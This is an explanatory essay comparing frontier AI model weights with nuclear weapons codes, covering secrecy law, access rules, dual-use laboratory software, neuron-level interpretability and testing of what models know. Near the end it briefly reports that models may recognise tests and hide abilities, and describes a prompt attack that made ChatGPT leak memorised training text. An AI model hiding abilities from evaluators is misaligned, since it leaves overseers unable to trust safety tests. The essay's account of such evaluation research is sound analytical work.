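# Why Frontier AI Model Weights Are Not Like Nuclear Weapons Codes, and Where They Are

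## What are weapons codes, and why compare AI weights with them?

Weapons codes are computer programs that simulate how a nuclear weapon, or a part of one, behaves. Weapons scientists in the United States use them to design warheads and to judge whether those in the stockpile would still work, and the government keeps the codes secret under laws that Congress wrote for nuclear information. Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what an artificial intelligence (AI) model does. Like a weapons code, a model's weights can be stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, may also contain knowledge that would help someone build a bomb. These similarities make the secrecy of weapons codes a possible precedent for classifying frontier weights.

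How good a precedent weapons codes are for AI weights depends on what each kind of file is for, whether officials can find out what a model's weights contain, whether engineers can remove the dangerous knowledge and keep the rest, who owns the file, and how much of its value comes from wide use.

### What a weapons code does

Jimmy Fung, who directs the physics codes at Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains the method with a mug of coffee in *Codes Opener*, the laboratory's introduction for general readers (Gibson, 2025). To predict how the coffee and the cup will behave, a physicist starts with equations for the heat, the liquid and the material of the cup. Physicists call such a set of equations a model, which is unrelated to an AI model. Programmers then turn the equations into code, in languages such as C++ and Fortran, by dividing continuous quantities into small separate pieces that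 a computer can work through one after another. Running the code produces a simulation, which is mostly a long record of numbers, though the laboratory often turns it into pictures. Simulations need a supercomputer and can take days, weeks or months.

Scientists need more than a program to simulate a nuclear weapon. In *Statement for the Record* (2000), Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh described a complete package to the Senate while defending their handling of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who had copied such a package onto portable tapes. The source codes did the calculating, input files gave the exact dimensions and geometry of American weapons, and data files held the properties of the materials and results from past nuclear tests. A run predicts how the design would perform, and scientists can compare that prediction with measurements from a real explosion.

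No code works all of this out from basic physics. Some of the processes take too much computing to simulate in full, and scientists do not completely understand others, so programmers use approximations with adjustable numbers. Designers often call these numbers "knobs", according to the National Research Council's *The Quality of Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013). When testing was still under way, scientists could run the code, explode the device and adjust the knobs until the calculation matched the measurements. The United States carried out more than 1,000 full-scale tests, so a tuned code has some of their results built into it, separate from the data files that come with it.

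After the United States stopped full-scale testing in 1992, scientists had to rely much more on the codes. Warheads change even when nobody means to change them. Plutonium and other materials age, suppliers stop making some of the originals, and factories alter their methods, so a refurbished warhead is never quite the same as the one tested in Nevada. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) said that codes tuned on old tests could be trusted for small departures from a tested design but might be invalid for larger ones. Ten years earlier, the National Research Council was somewhat more positive and credited the old codes with predicting the behavior of devices they had not been tuned on. Both described the same remedy, which was to replace adjustable parameters with better physics, check the results against experiments that stop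 short of a nuclear explosion, and buy bigger computers.

### Who may use one

Weapons codes fall under a legal category called Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from its creation, whoever creates it, under a doctrine lawyers call "born secret". Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, point out that the doctrine would apply to a Princeton undergraduate who worked out the information alone. In 1979 the government relied on it to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.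 In practice, the doctrine has an exception. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials presume that new information within the definition is classified until the Department of Energy's Office of Classification rules on it. But when private people generate the information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify it, and must do so in writing.

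The Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), or Order 452.8A, sets the current rules on access. The department approved it on August 5, 2026 to replace a 2011 order. The new order also abolished a special category that had covered weapon design codes by name. To see the data, a person must have a clearance and a need to know. The clearance can be a Q or an L, the two kinds the Department of Energy issues, or an ordinary Secret or Top Secret clearance together with a "read-in", a briefing on handling nuclear data. Information that reveals how a bomb or warhead works, or the design of its components, carries an extra label, Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information, and holders of ordinary clearances need a further briefing before they may see it.

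| Clearance | Confidential Restricted Data | Secret | Secret, with design label | Top Secret | Top Secret, with design label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department Q | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy Department L | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Top Secret, read-in and design briefing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Top Secret and read-in | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Secret and read-in | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

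According to Reno and Freeh, everything on Lee's tapes was Secret or Confidential Restricted Data. A package that includes a warhead's geometry also seems to fit the design label's definition. That would put it in the third column of answers and limit it to people with a Q clearance, or a Top Secret clearance and both briefings.

A security clearance alone does not give a person access to nuclear weapon data. The person must also have a need to know, which is an official finding that they require particular classified information for authorized government work. The department requires this finding both for nuclear weapon data in general and for the specific item. Anyone who sends such data must first check the recipient's clearance and need to know. Staff must keep extra copies to a minimum, and the data may exist only on networks that can enforce these rules for each person and each item.

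Foreign nationals can get access only under an agreement for cooperation, which the Atomic Energy Act authorizes the United States to make with another government. The best known is the 1958 agreement with Britain. A physicist from a country without such an agreement cannot get access, even with great talent and a spotless record.

### What model weights are, and what it means to hold them

A language model's weights are the numbers that training produces. They start out random. A program runs huge quantities of text through the model, which predicts each next fragment, and after each batch the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right fragments more probable. To run the trained model, a computer converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long chain of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment.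 It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

Weapons codes are also fitted to a small extent, because people adjust numbers in them, called knobs, until the output agrees with the data. But the knobs are part of equations that physicists wrote. In a language model, the structure around the fitted numbers is fairly simple and general, and nearly everything particular to the model is in those numbers.

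Most people use a frontier model by sending requests over the internet to the company's computers, which run the model and return an answer. The company can record these exchanges, close accounts, replace the model, or add an output filter, which is software that screens conversations and blocks some of them. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on other computers, outside the company's control. In a study of how companies could protect their weights, the research organization RAND (2024) found that a thief would also need only computing power and a description of the model's architecture to run a stolen model without restriction, and might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The developer of an open-weight model has released the weights to everyone, and RAND saw no point in guarding particular copies after that.

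A company can let people use a model without letting them hold the file. A laboratory could likewise let a colleague run a weapons code without copying it, but in law there is little difference between the two kinds of access. The results of simulating a real warhead would normally be Restricted Data too, and the person reading them would need the same clearance and need to know.

### The argument from precedent

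Few writers have set weights directly beside weapons codes. Put as strongly as its parts allow, the argument goes:

1. A weapons code and a set of model weights are both files, and whoever has the file can run it.
2. Both can carry knowledge that would help someone make a nuclear weapon.
3. Nobody can recall a file once someone has copied it.
4. American nuclear secrecy law attaches to information, whoever made it.

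The government may treat a frontier model's weights as it treats a weapons code, keeping them secret from creation and limiting access to cleared people with a need to know.

The Lee case is the best evidence that copies cannot be recalled. The FBI interviewed more than 1,000 people and examined more than a million computer files, but did not know that Lee had duplicated some of the tapes until he disclosed it during plea negotiations. At least seven tapes, and possibly 14 or more, were then unaccounted for. This account comes from Reno and Freeh, who were defending a troubled prosecution. Lee pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts, the judge apologized to him for how the government had held him in custody, defense experts maintained that the material was already public, and the FBI found no direct evidence that he had passed secrets to a foreign government. None of this accounts for the missing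 tapes. AI companies have had the same problem. By 2024, RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

Weapons codes and model weights are both files, but they differ in size and in how much expertise they take to use. Lee copied the equivalent of 400,000 pages, or about a gigabyte of plain text. RAND put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes, at least a thousand times as much, and thought their size would make theft easier to notice or prevent. Stephen Younger, who led the nuclear weapons work at Los Alamos, testified at Lee's bail hearing in December 1999 that the codes and their data could "change the global strategic balance". Specter (2000), in *Report on the Investigation of Espionage Allegations Against Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, emphasized that line, but Younger had added the condition that the codes be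 combined with someone who knew how to use them. A weapons code is close to useless to anyone who isn't a weapons designer, while a language model takes questions in plain English. If a model's weights did hold serious weapons knowledge, they would be the more dangerous file in this respect, provided the thief had the computers to run the model.

A weapons code certainly carries weapons knowledge, because scientists put it there and the code would be worthless without it. A model's weights might carry it, either because some of the training text did or because the model can combine public facts into something that no public document contains. Zhang and Henderson take the second possibility seriously. They note that Howard Morland wrote the *Progressive* article from public sources and interviews, and they think a model that did the same could well break the law on communicating Restricted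 Data.

The legal claim is sound as far as it goes. The federal rule separates information, meaning facts, data or knowledge, from the medium that contains it, so Restricted Data is equally secret on paper, on tape and, presumably, in a set of weights. But because the rule covers information, it does not apply to a file merely because the file is powerful or hard to recall. Zhang and Henderson similarly suggest that an open-weight model might be born secret if someone could retrieve nuclear information from its weights, and even then perhaps only the weights that account for that information would be. If a company keeps the weights to itself and can stop the model from giving nuclear answers, perhaps only the answers would be born secret. They write about the Atomic Energy Act and the power of American states to regulate AI. They do not discuss weapons codes, and they end by doubting that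 restricting information is the right tool.

Together, the four premises support only the narrow conclusion that weights containing Restricted Data are Restricted Data. The argument from precedent goes further and would put all frontier weights under the regime for weapons codes. Its advocates therefore have to show either that frontier models in general contain Restricted Data, or that the mere chance that they do justifies restricting the whole file.

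### Three kinds of model

"The weights of a frontier model" can mean at least three things, and the argument fares differently with each.

Ordinarily, a company trains a commercial model on public, licensed and privately made data, then sells access to it or, if the model is open-weight, lets anyone download it. No official has given the company secrets to train on. It is still an open question whether the weights contain something that the law would call Restricted Data, and the government has thought it worth checking. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), nuclear specialists at the Department of Energy spent months in a top secret environment probing Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, for sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic believed that no one had used a frontier model in such a setting before.

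The next case is a commercial model that someone has copied onto a classified network without changing its training. The Pentagon now does this routinely. For a time, Claude was one of the only language models approved for its classified networks. Fortune (2026) traced that arrangement to a 2024 deal in which the software firm Palantir and Amazon's cloud business supplied the secure systems that hosted Claude. After falling out with Anthropic over limits on military use, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other companies on May 1, 2026, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Oracle became the eighth later that day. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the approvals covered networks that handle secret data, though some of the companies were still settling terms. Los Alamos, where many of the weapons codes come from,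 has OpenAI weights on one of its own supercomputers.

A classified copy of a model resembles a weapons code in that it sits on a guarded network that only cleared people can reach. But the secrets there are the users' questions, the documents they give the model, and the answers that draw on those documents. The weights can be identical to those that serve the company's paying customers, and deleting the classified copy would leave the commercial one running. Running a model on a secret network is therefore no evidence that its weights are secret.

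A model that the government trained on classified data would be a different case. According to The Decoder, which drew on reporting by *MIT Technology Review* in March 2026, AI models could until then read classified data but not learn from it. The Pentagon was planning to train copies of commercial models on classified material in accredited data centers, after measuring how well they did with unclassified data. It would own the data. Company staff would get clearance to see any of it only in rare cases, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. The examples in these accounts are surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, which are ordinary military secrets, not Restricted Data.

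Training of this kind could leave traces of the secrets in the weights, which would make the file sensitive wherever it went. It would also make need-to-know rules harder to enforce. A database can show a report to one analyst and hide it from another, but a trained model uses the same weights for everyone, so its answers might reveal the report's contents to an analyst with no need to know them. If the training data included nuclear weapon data, the Department of Energy's order would allow it only on a network that could distinguish analysts with a need to know from those without.

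## Do weapons codes really have a single purpose?

The simplest objection to treating model weights like weapons codes is that weapons codes are only for nuclear weapons, while people use frontier models for almost anything they can put into words. Few would dispute the claim about frontier models, but the claim about weapons codes is shakier, because the laboratories that write them have also produced widely used engineering software from much of the same physics.

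### How officials defined a weapons code

The best official evidence for a single purpose is Sigma 18, a category of nuclear weapon data that the Department of Energy created in 2011 and abolished in August 2026. Sigma categories further restrict access to especially sensitive weapon data. Sigma 18 covered information that would help a country build a credible weapon by copying a proven American one, without nuclear tests or with very little research. Three of the five items on the Department's list were complete designs of weapons or their stages, and the other two were weapon design codes. One covered codes that calculate in one dimension, such as outward from the center of a sphere, and that combine hydrodynamics (how material flows under extreme pressure), radiation transport (how radiation moves through it) and nuclear burn. The other covered two- and three-dimensional codes, without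 specifying their physics.

The department defined these codes by what they calculate and by what a foreign government could do with them. But the listed physics alone doesn't distinguish weapons codes from other codes. A laser fusion code can also combine hydrodynamics, radiation transport and thermonuclear burn in two or three dimensions. It is off the list only because of the words "weapon design," and an official would already have to know what a program was for to apply them.

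The Sigma 18 category made little practical difference inside the weapons complex. The department described it as "not a managed program" there and presumed that workers in the complex with a Q clearance were authorized, subject to need to know. Outsiders, such as Defense Department staff, needed separate approval from headquarters and had to renew it at least once a year.

The Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a booklet for document reviewers published in May, still listed Sigma 18 as a current category. Three months later the department listed it as obsolete. The codes are still nuclear weapon data, so they did not become public, and the earlier rules on clearances, need to know and networks still apply. Restricted Data never becomes public automatically with age. However, outsiders no longer need the extra Sigma 18 approval, and the department no longer applies its flat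 ban on SIPRNet, the military's general network for secret information, to this material.

### Software that left the weapons laboratories

In 1976 John Hallquist, an engineer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wrote DYNA3D, a 5,000-line program that calculated how stress travels through the structure of a bomb dropped from a B-1 aircraft. The bomb would be released at low altitude and hit the ground at about 40 meters per second. *The History of LS-DYNA* (Benson, 2007) reports that no software then available could simulate such an impact in three dimensions. The bomb project ended, but Livermore had already published a manual for DYNA3D, and it put the program in the public domain in 1978. Carmakers have since used it to simulate crashes, brewers to design beer cans, and surgeons to study how fluid flows through the heart (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *Big Ideas Labs Looks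 at DYNA3D*, 2024). The Computer History Museum's *Car Crash Simulation* traces LS-DYNA, the earliest crash-test software, back to DYNA3D.

DYNA3D was a weapons code in the broad sense, because it simulated how part of a nuclear weapon behaves. But it calculated how a structure bends and breaks on impact, which is much the same problem for a bomb casing as for a car door. It did not simulate a nuclear explosion, and it would not have belonged on the Sigma 18 list.

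Particle transport codes, which calculate how neutrons, X-rays and other radiation move through matter, are a better test. A committee of the National Academies found that these calculations take up most of the computing time in a typical weapon simulation. The committee also listed unclassified uses, including nuclear reactors, astrophysics, and medical diagnosis and treatment. The best known of these codes is MCNP, which simulates many individual particles, picks the outcome of each collision at random according to known probabilities, and adds up the results. Los Alamos National Laboratory assembled it in 1977 from several older special-purpose codes and released a version for public distribution in 1983. By the committee's count in 2013, it had more than 10,000 users worldwide. Los Alamos lists reactor design, radiation shielding, oil-well logging and medical physics among its applications.

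There is less evidence of civilian uses for shock physics codes, which simulate how solid materials deform under violent impact or explosion. Sandia National Laboratories, the third American weapons laboratory, describes two of them, CTH and ALEGRA, in general terms in its software guide, *Integrated Codes*, and mentions high-energy physics as an application of ALEGRA. It also reports that other national security programs use its simulation tools, but those are not really civilian uses. Sandia has released more of its software in neighboring fields. Its open-source Trilinos library solves equations for many kinds of scientific program, and the National Academies committee called its LAMMPS code a de facto standard for simulating molecules in materials science.

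### Lasnex

Fusion codes are the codes most similar to weapons codes outside the weapons program. Laser fusion compresses a tiny capsule of fuel until its atoms fuse and release energy, and the field's pioneers learned about compression from bombs. John Nuckolls, who later directed Livermore, joined its thermonuclear design division in 1955. Nuckolls (2021) recalled learning there that practical thermonuclear explosives depend on very high densities. During that time he also studied how the laboratory developed and used its weapon design codes.

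In 1970 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began work on Lasnex, a fusion code that the physicist George Zimmerman created. Its models of how a target absorbs laser light grew out of an earlier program by his colleague Ray Kidder. According to the laboratory's *Cracking the Fusion Code(s)* (2025), Lasnex was the first two-dimensional code to include all the physics that mattered for this kind of fusion. In 1975 its users simulated the first experiment to prove that lasers could start thermonuclear burn. Later versions added X-ray transport, and scientists at all three weapons laboratories use it.

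Calculations of how lasers could compress material to high density were secret from the start. *Classification Bulletin WNP-35* (1970), from the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Department of Energy, made them Secret Restricted Data. The government then opened the field in stages. Significant parts of Livermore's fusion experiments and models were still secret when the department decided in December 1993 to release portions of the program, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994). The department's *Declassification Determination* on Lasnex later declassified all the code's output for unclassified fusion targets, except data that other rules keep secret. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Department of Energy Declassification Decisions*, dates this decision to April 4, 2018. So for 48 years after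 work on Lasnex began, the results of simulating even an unclassified target could be Restricted Data. The 2018 decision did not cover the code itself, which is still under export control.

Its younger companion, HYDRA, has spread more widely. Livermore began writing it in 1994 for simulations in two and three dimensions, and researchers at universities and other national laboratories now use it too. Before the December 2022 experiment in which Livermore first achieved ignition, HYDRA simulations predicted that the energy yield would rise more than 2.5 times over the previous shot, and the result fell within the predicted range. But the laser facility that ran this experiment carries out hundreds each year, mainly to support the nuclear stockpile, and only a fraction of them aim at ignition.

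Even weapons codes, the narrowest programs in the field, have more than one use, including civilian ones. The integrated codes at Livermore and Los Alamos combine all the main physical processes in a warhead, and the department first saw them primarily as tools for weapons design. The National Academies committee found that they had also proved valuable for designing fusion capsules, exploring basic science, and working against the spread of nuclear weapons.

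### Which parts are secret

The government can share HYDRA with universities and keep a warhead code secret because most of the science in both is public. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, officials presume that mathematics, physics and engineering are unclassified. They presume that data on the properties of materials are classified when the data both describe conditions that occur in nuclear explosions and are "principally useful only for design and analysis of nuclear weapons". Purpose therefore matters in the law, but here it applies to data about materials, not to whole programs.

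A review group under Albert Narath considered codes directly, in the Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997). Policy then dated from a time when only weapons designers had enormous computers and the skill to write such simulations. By the 1990s many research centers had both, and the group thought that working with uncleared scientists could improve the methods that weapons designers use. It concluded that only certain combinations of methods and certain special techniques still needed protection. Codes that were already secret should stay so. A new code should be secret if it met any of four tests:

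- It contains weapon design information.
- Its programmers have adjusted it to match nuclear tests or other secret experiments.
- It contains secret data on the properties of materials.
- It uses, or refers to, special methods or combinations of methods specific to weapons.

These were recommendations, but they show where the sensitivity lies. The group reasoned the same way about equations of state, which relate a material's density, temperature and pressure. It would have made these public for most elements, but not for uranium and plutonium. It would also have kept secret any already classified figures that weapons designers used in their calculations, because comparisons with secret experiments might have influenced them. The same worry applies to a model that the government has trained on classified results.

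The first three tests depend on a code's contents, regardless of its purpose. A program for studying stars would be secret if someone had tuned it to American nuclear tests. Having many uses does not exempt a program from nuclear secrecy, which complicates the claim that weapons codes differ from model weights because they have a single purpose.

### Abilities that nobody listed

Nobody could write a Sigma 18 entry for a frontier model. Its developer decides how large the model is, which text it learns from, and which tasks it practices afterward, and companies do deliberately train for some abilities, especially programming. But no engineer writes a knowledge of tax law into the weights, and nobody can work out everything the finished model can do from how it was trained, so people have to test it. OpenAI trained GPT-3, announced in 2020, simply to predict the next fragment of text, and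 its researchers then tested it on translation, arithmetic, and many other tasks to see what it had learned. For the same reason, nuclear specialists at the Department of Energy spent months questioning Claude 3 Sonnet. When the Commerce Department moved to control exports of weights in 2025, it described the models by the amount of computing used to train them, not by what they could do.

Weapons codes are less orderly than this comparison implies. The National Academies committee found that the integrated codes at Livermore and Los Alamos had no systematic documentation of their physics, algorithms or design, and that the laboratories relied on the developers to remember it. A typical code at Livermore had between 750,000 and a million lines, plus about three million in shared libraries. A newcomer could spend years learning what such a program did. Users also find applications that the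 author never had in mind, as when a code written at Livermore in 1976 was later applied to beer cans.

Still, a physicist with the source code can look up which equations are in it. And the brewers had found a new use for a structural stress calculation that Hallquist had deliberately built. But people who test a new language model are often finding out whether it has a given ability at all.

### From narrow to general

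The table runs from the file with the narrowest range of uses to the one with the widest.

| File | What determines its abilities | Range of use |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated weapons code | Equations and data its programmers chose | Warheads, with some fusion, basic science and counter-proliferation work |
| Fusion code, such as Lasnex or HYDRA | Equations and data its programmers chose | Fusion experiments and related physics |
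| General transport code, such as MCNP | Equations its programmers chose, applied to whatever object the user describes | Medicine, oil wells, reactors, shielding |
| AI model trained for one science | Training data from one field | Questions within that field |
| Frontier model | Training data from nearly every field | No settled limit |

Government control loosens from the first row to the third. An integrated weapons code is Restricted Data, a fusion code is export-controlled but available to university partners, and MCNP has thousands of users outside the government.

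The fourth row is the hardest to place because models of this kind vary so much. Livermore has trained AI models on tens of thousands of HYDRA simulations, and fusion scientists use the models to estimate the likely results of experiments. Such a model consists of weights, like a frontier model, but it is probably narrower than HYDRA because it was trained on HYDRA's output. A model trained on the whole literature of chemistry could answer questions across the subject and would belong where the table puts it. Weights are general only when their training is broad, so a model trained only on warhead simulations would go in the top row.

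Weapons codes and frontier weights differ only in degree in their range of uses, though the gap between MCNP and a frontier model is very wide. The difference in how people learn what each can do is closer to one of kind. Programmers write a weapons code's functions, and officials can list them. A frontier model gets its abilities from training, and its own developer has to discover what they are.

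This is a good reason not to classify frontier weights as a group, the way Sigma 18 covered weapon design codes. It is a weaker defense for any particular model, because the government could concede that the model has many peaceful uses and still argue that its weights contain Restricted Data. The makers of a weapons code know whether it contains Restricted Data because they know which tests they tuned it to. For a commercial model, someone has to examine the weights or prompt the model to find out.

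## Can anyone find out what weapons knowledge a model's weights contain?

The government can usually tell what is secret in a weapons code because it employs people to check. These people, whom the Department of Energy calls derivative classifiers, are trained for the work and have authority over particular subjects. They use classification guides, which divide a subject into topics and state whether information on each topic is secret, and at what level. A classifier compares a document with the guide, marks it with the highest level that anything in it requires, and records which guide supported the decision so that a colleague can check it later.

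This method suits a weapons code because a reviewer can examine the source code, input files, data files and manuals one at a time. The Narath group's four tests for new codes work the same way, since each test concerns what went into the code.

In practice, the review cannot be that thorough. The codes are so long and poorly documented that probably no one compares every line with a guide. Some of the most sensitive contents are also impossible to recognize on sight. A parameter that programmers adjusted to match a nuclear test appears in the file as an ordinary number, and a reviewer knows it is sensitive only if someone remembers or recorded where it came from. Model weights have the same problem on a far larger scale, because they consist of billions or even trillions of such numbers.

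Officials can consult the program's history to learn what a nuclear weapons code contains. When in doubt, they can keep the whole code secret with little disruption, since its users already have clearances. A company also knows its model's history and can search the training data for nuclear material. But the documents it finds don't show what the model learned from them or what it can do by combining them.

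### How a model holds a fact

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with many neurons. A neuron computes one number from the output of earlier layers. When that number is far from zero, the neuron "fires" and adds a fixed pattern of numbers, scaled by how strongly it fired, to a running total that later layers use. The weights determine what makes each neuron fire and which pattern it adds. After the last layer, the model turns the total into probabilities for the next fragment of text.

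No line in the weights file states that Paris is the capital of France. When the model completes that sentence, many neurons push it toward "Paris", some perhaps because the text mentions France and others because it mentions capitals. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from an Anthropic fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off to see which ones a fact depended on. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got the fact wrong. A neuron can also serve several facts. In one of Meta's open-weight Llama models, they found a neuron that pushes the model toward "John" both when it is naming John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is naming the writer of John's Gospel. A reviewer with a classification guide would struggle to decide which topic that neuron belongs to.

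A model can also give answers that its weights do not store. A model that can multiply will give the product of two long numbers even if that product never appeared in its training data. A model might similarly combine public facts about weapons, as Howard Morland did for *The Progressive*. Current models can reason at length and use documents and other software, so their answers depend partly on how long they work and what the user gives them.

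The best objection to this part of the contrast is that a weapons code doesn't contain the results of simulations nobody has run, either. Officials judge the code and its results separately, as the Department of Energy did with Lasnex. They could decide this in advance because they knew what kind of output Lasnex produces. But nobody could write a rule in advance for everything a frontier model might output.

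### Reading the neurons

Interpretability is the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a model do. For years the results on single neurons were discouraging. One neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In 2023 Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small language model for how well a person could explain them, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. The same year, OpenAI researchers could interpret about 1.7 percent of neurons by their most generous measure.

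Most researchers blamed superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. If so, anyone reading the network would first have to untangle these combinations, usually by training a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the network's activity into units that are easier to interpret.

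In 2026 several groups argued that neurons had been underrated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons could account for a model's computations with as few units as sparse autoencoders could. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further. It argues that the field misread its own classic examples, including one that Cammarata had helped to find. The essay reports audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, that treat a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles". About 90 percent of poles had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

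Cammarata thinks most of the apparent muddle comes from neurons extending what they detect during training. For example, a neuron that detects the letters "iy" comes to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end of training would think the neuron detected unrelated things. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how "one thing" is defined and how much weak activity the researcher counts.

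The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports the claim with experiments on a different Qwen model. AI agents studied neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Another model then used each description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and it was right 95 percent of the time when the comparison was with random text. The agents could also write passages that made a neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion text fragments. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

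Shone and Dunlap reach a similar view by looking at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the running total. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. It took many neurons to hold a fact, but these generally represented concepts related to it. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts "although distributed, are still readable".

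This progress undercuts the common claim that a model's weights are simply a black box. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several standard interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment that seemed to find social emotions in the brain scan of a dead fish. To guard against such false findings, researchers need to show that their explanations beat some meaningful alternative, and Tigges and colleagues did include comparisons with random directions in the network.

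Size is another difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each fragment of text for its predictions to stay almost as good. Across 23 open models, larger ones generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, which has only 27 billion weights. The study didn't test Cammarata's 90 percent figure, though a test is planned. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that no one outside the leading companies knows how well these methods work on closed models, but expects at least some of the work to transfer. Cammarata reports similar results for open models with up to trillions of weights.

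### Why a list of neurons is not an inventory

If Cammarata is right about every percentage, an inspector could make a long list of neurons with sensible descriptions of most of them. The list would show that the model has neurons for neutrons, for metals and for the word "John", but not which statements about neutrons and metals the model can make. A statement comes from many neurons acting together, and there are far too many possible combinations to list. Shone and Dunlap could trace facts because they began with the fact and looked for the neurons, but an inspector making an inventory would have to begin with the neurons and work out the facts.

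The largest Gemma 3 has about 1.3 million neurons, since the 286,000 it needed were 21.5 percent of its total. If 2 to 4 percent of its neurons' poles were unexplained, as in Cammarata's audits, tens of thousands of poles would remain to be checked. Even a complete list would omit whatever the model works out while answering.

So both pieces of research make it easier to look for particular knowledge in a model, but neither makes an inventory of its knowledge possible. An inspector worried about one subject could find the neurons that respond to it and watch when they fire. It may be easier still to see what extra training has changed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviors that someone had deliberately trained in. If the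 government trained a commercial model further on classified data, it might use a similar comparison to see what that training had left in the model, though it would already know what the data were.

### Asking the model

Nobody can read the knowledge out of a model's weights, so people question and test the model to find out what it knows or can do. This is called elicitation. A model may refuse to answer a question even when it knows the answer, so testers often use a version with less safety training. Anthropic used such a "helpful-only" variant for a test of influence operations described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Testers may also rephrase questions, give the model reference material, or let it work for longer.

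Suppose that testers put 3,000 questions about weapons to a model and none of the answers reveals anything secret. They cannot conclude that the rate of revealing answers is zero, but they can say how high it could plausibly be. If each question has a probability *p* of drawing a revealing answer, the probability that all 3,000 draw none is (1 − *p*)^3000. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

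(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.001.

The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, gives this bound by dividing 3 by the number of clean trials. To lower the bound to 1 in a million, testers would need about 3 million questions.

A rate of 1 in 1,000 could still produce many revealing answers in a popular product. If users asked a million similar questions, the bound would allow up to 1,000. The bound also holds only if the judges recognize every revealing answer. If they noticed only half, the true rate could be twice as high, or 1 in 500.

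The bound holds only if the testers drew their questions at random from the same pool as the questions that matter. If one dangerous topic makes up 1 in 10,000 of the pool, there is a 74 percent chance that a random sample of 3,000 will miss it. Someone who wants to build a weapon will concentrate on what they need and follow up on promising answers rather than pick questions at random. A good tester does the same, which is more likely to turn something up, but then the sample is no longer random and the formula no longer applies. A tester who finds nothing this way can say only that a skilled person looked hard and found nothing.

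Models may also behave differently when they are tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. The company was assessing whether its models might act against their developers' wishes, but a model that hides its abilities in tests would make a nuclear evaluation just as unreliable.

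Testers of a weapons code face some of these problems, since nobody can run it on every possible input. But they can also read its equations, compare them with the program's results, and learn from any mismatch. For model weights, most of the available evidence comes from running the model.

### Text that nobody knew was there

Studies of memorized text show that questioning a model can miss a lot of what its weights contain. In 2020 a team led by Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorized. They confirmed that 604 of them came word for word from the training data, though nobody had set out to teach the model these passages. Some contained people's names and contact details, and some had appeared in only one training document.

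Safety training can hide memorization without removing it. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and others tried to recover training text from ChatGPT. Ordinary conversation produced very little of it, and a tester might have reported that the model had memorized almost nothing. The researchers found an odd prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and release training text about 150 times as often. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 passages. OpenAI had presumably tested the chatbot in many ways before releasing it, and millions of people had used it before the researchers found the prompt.
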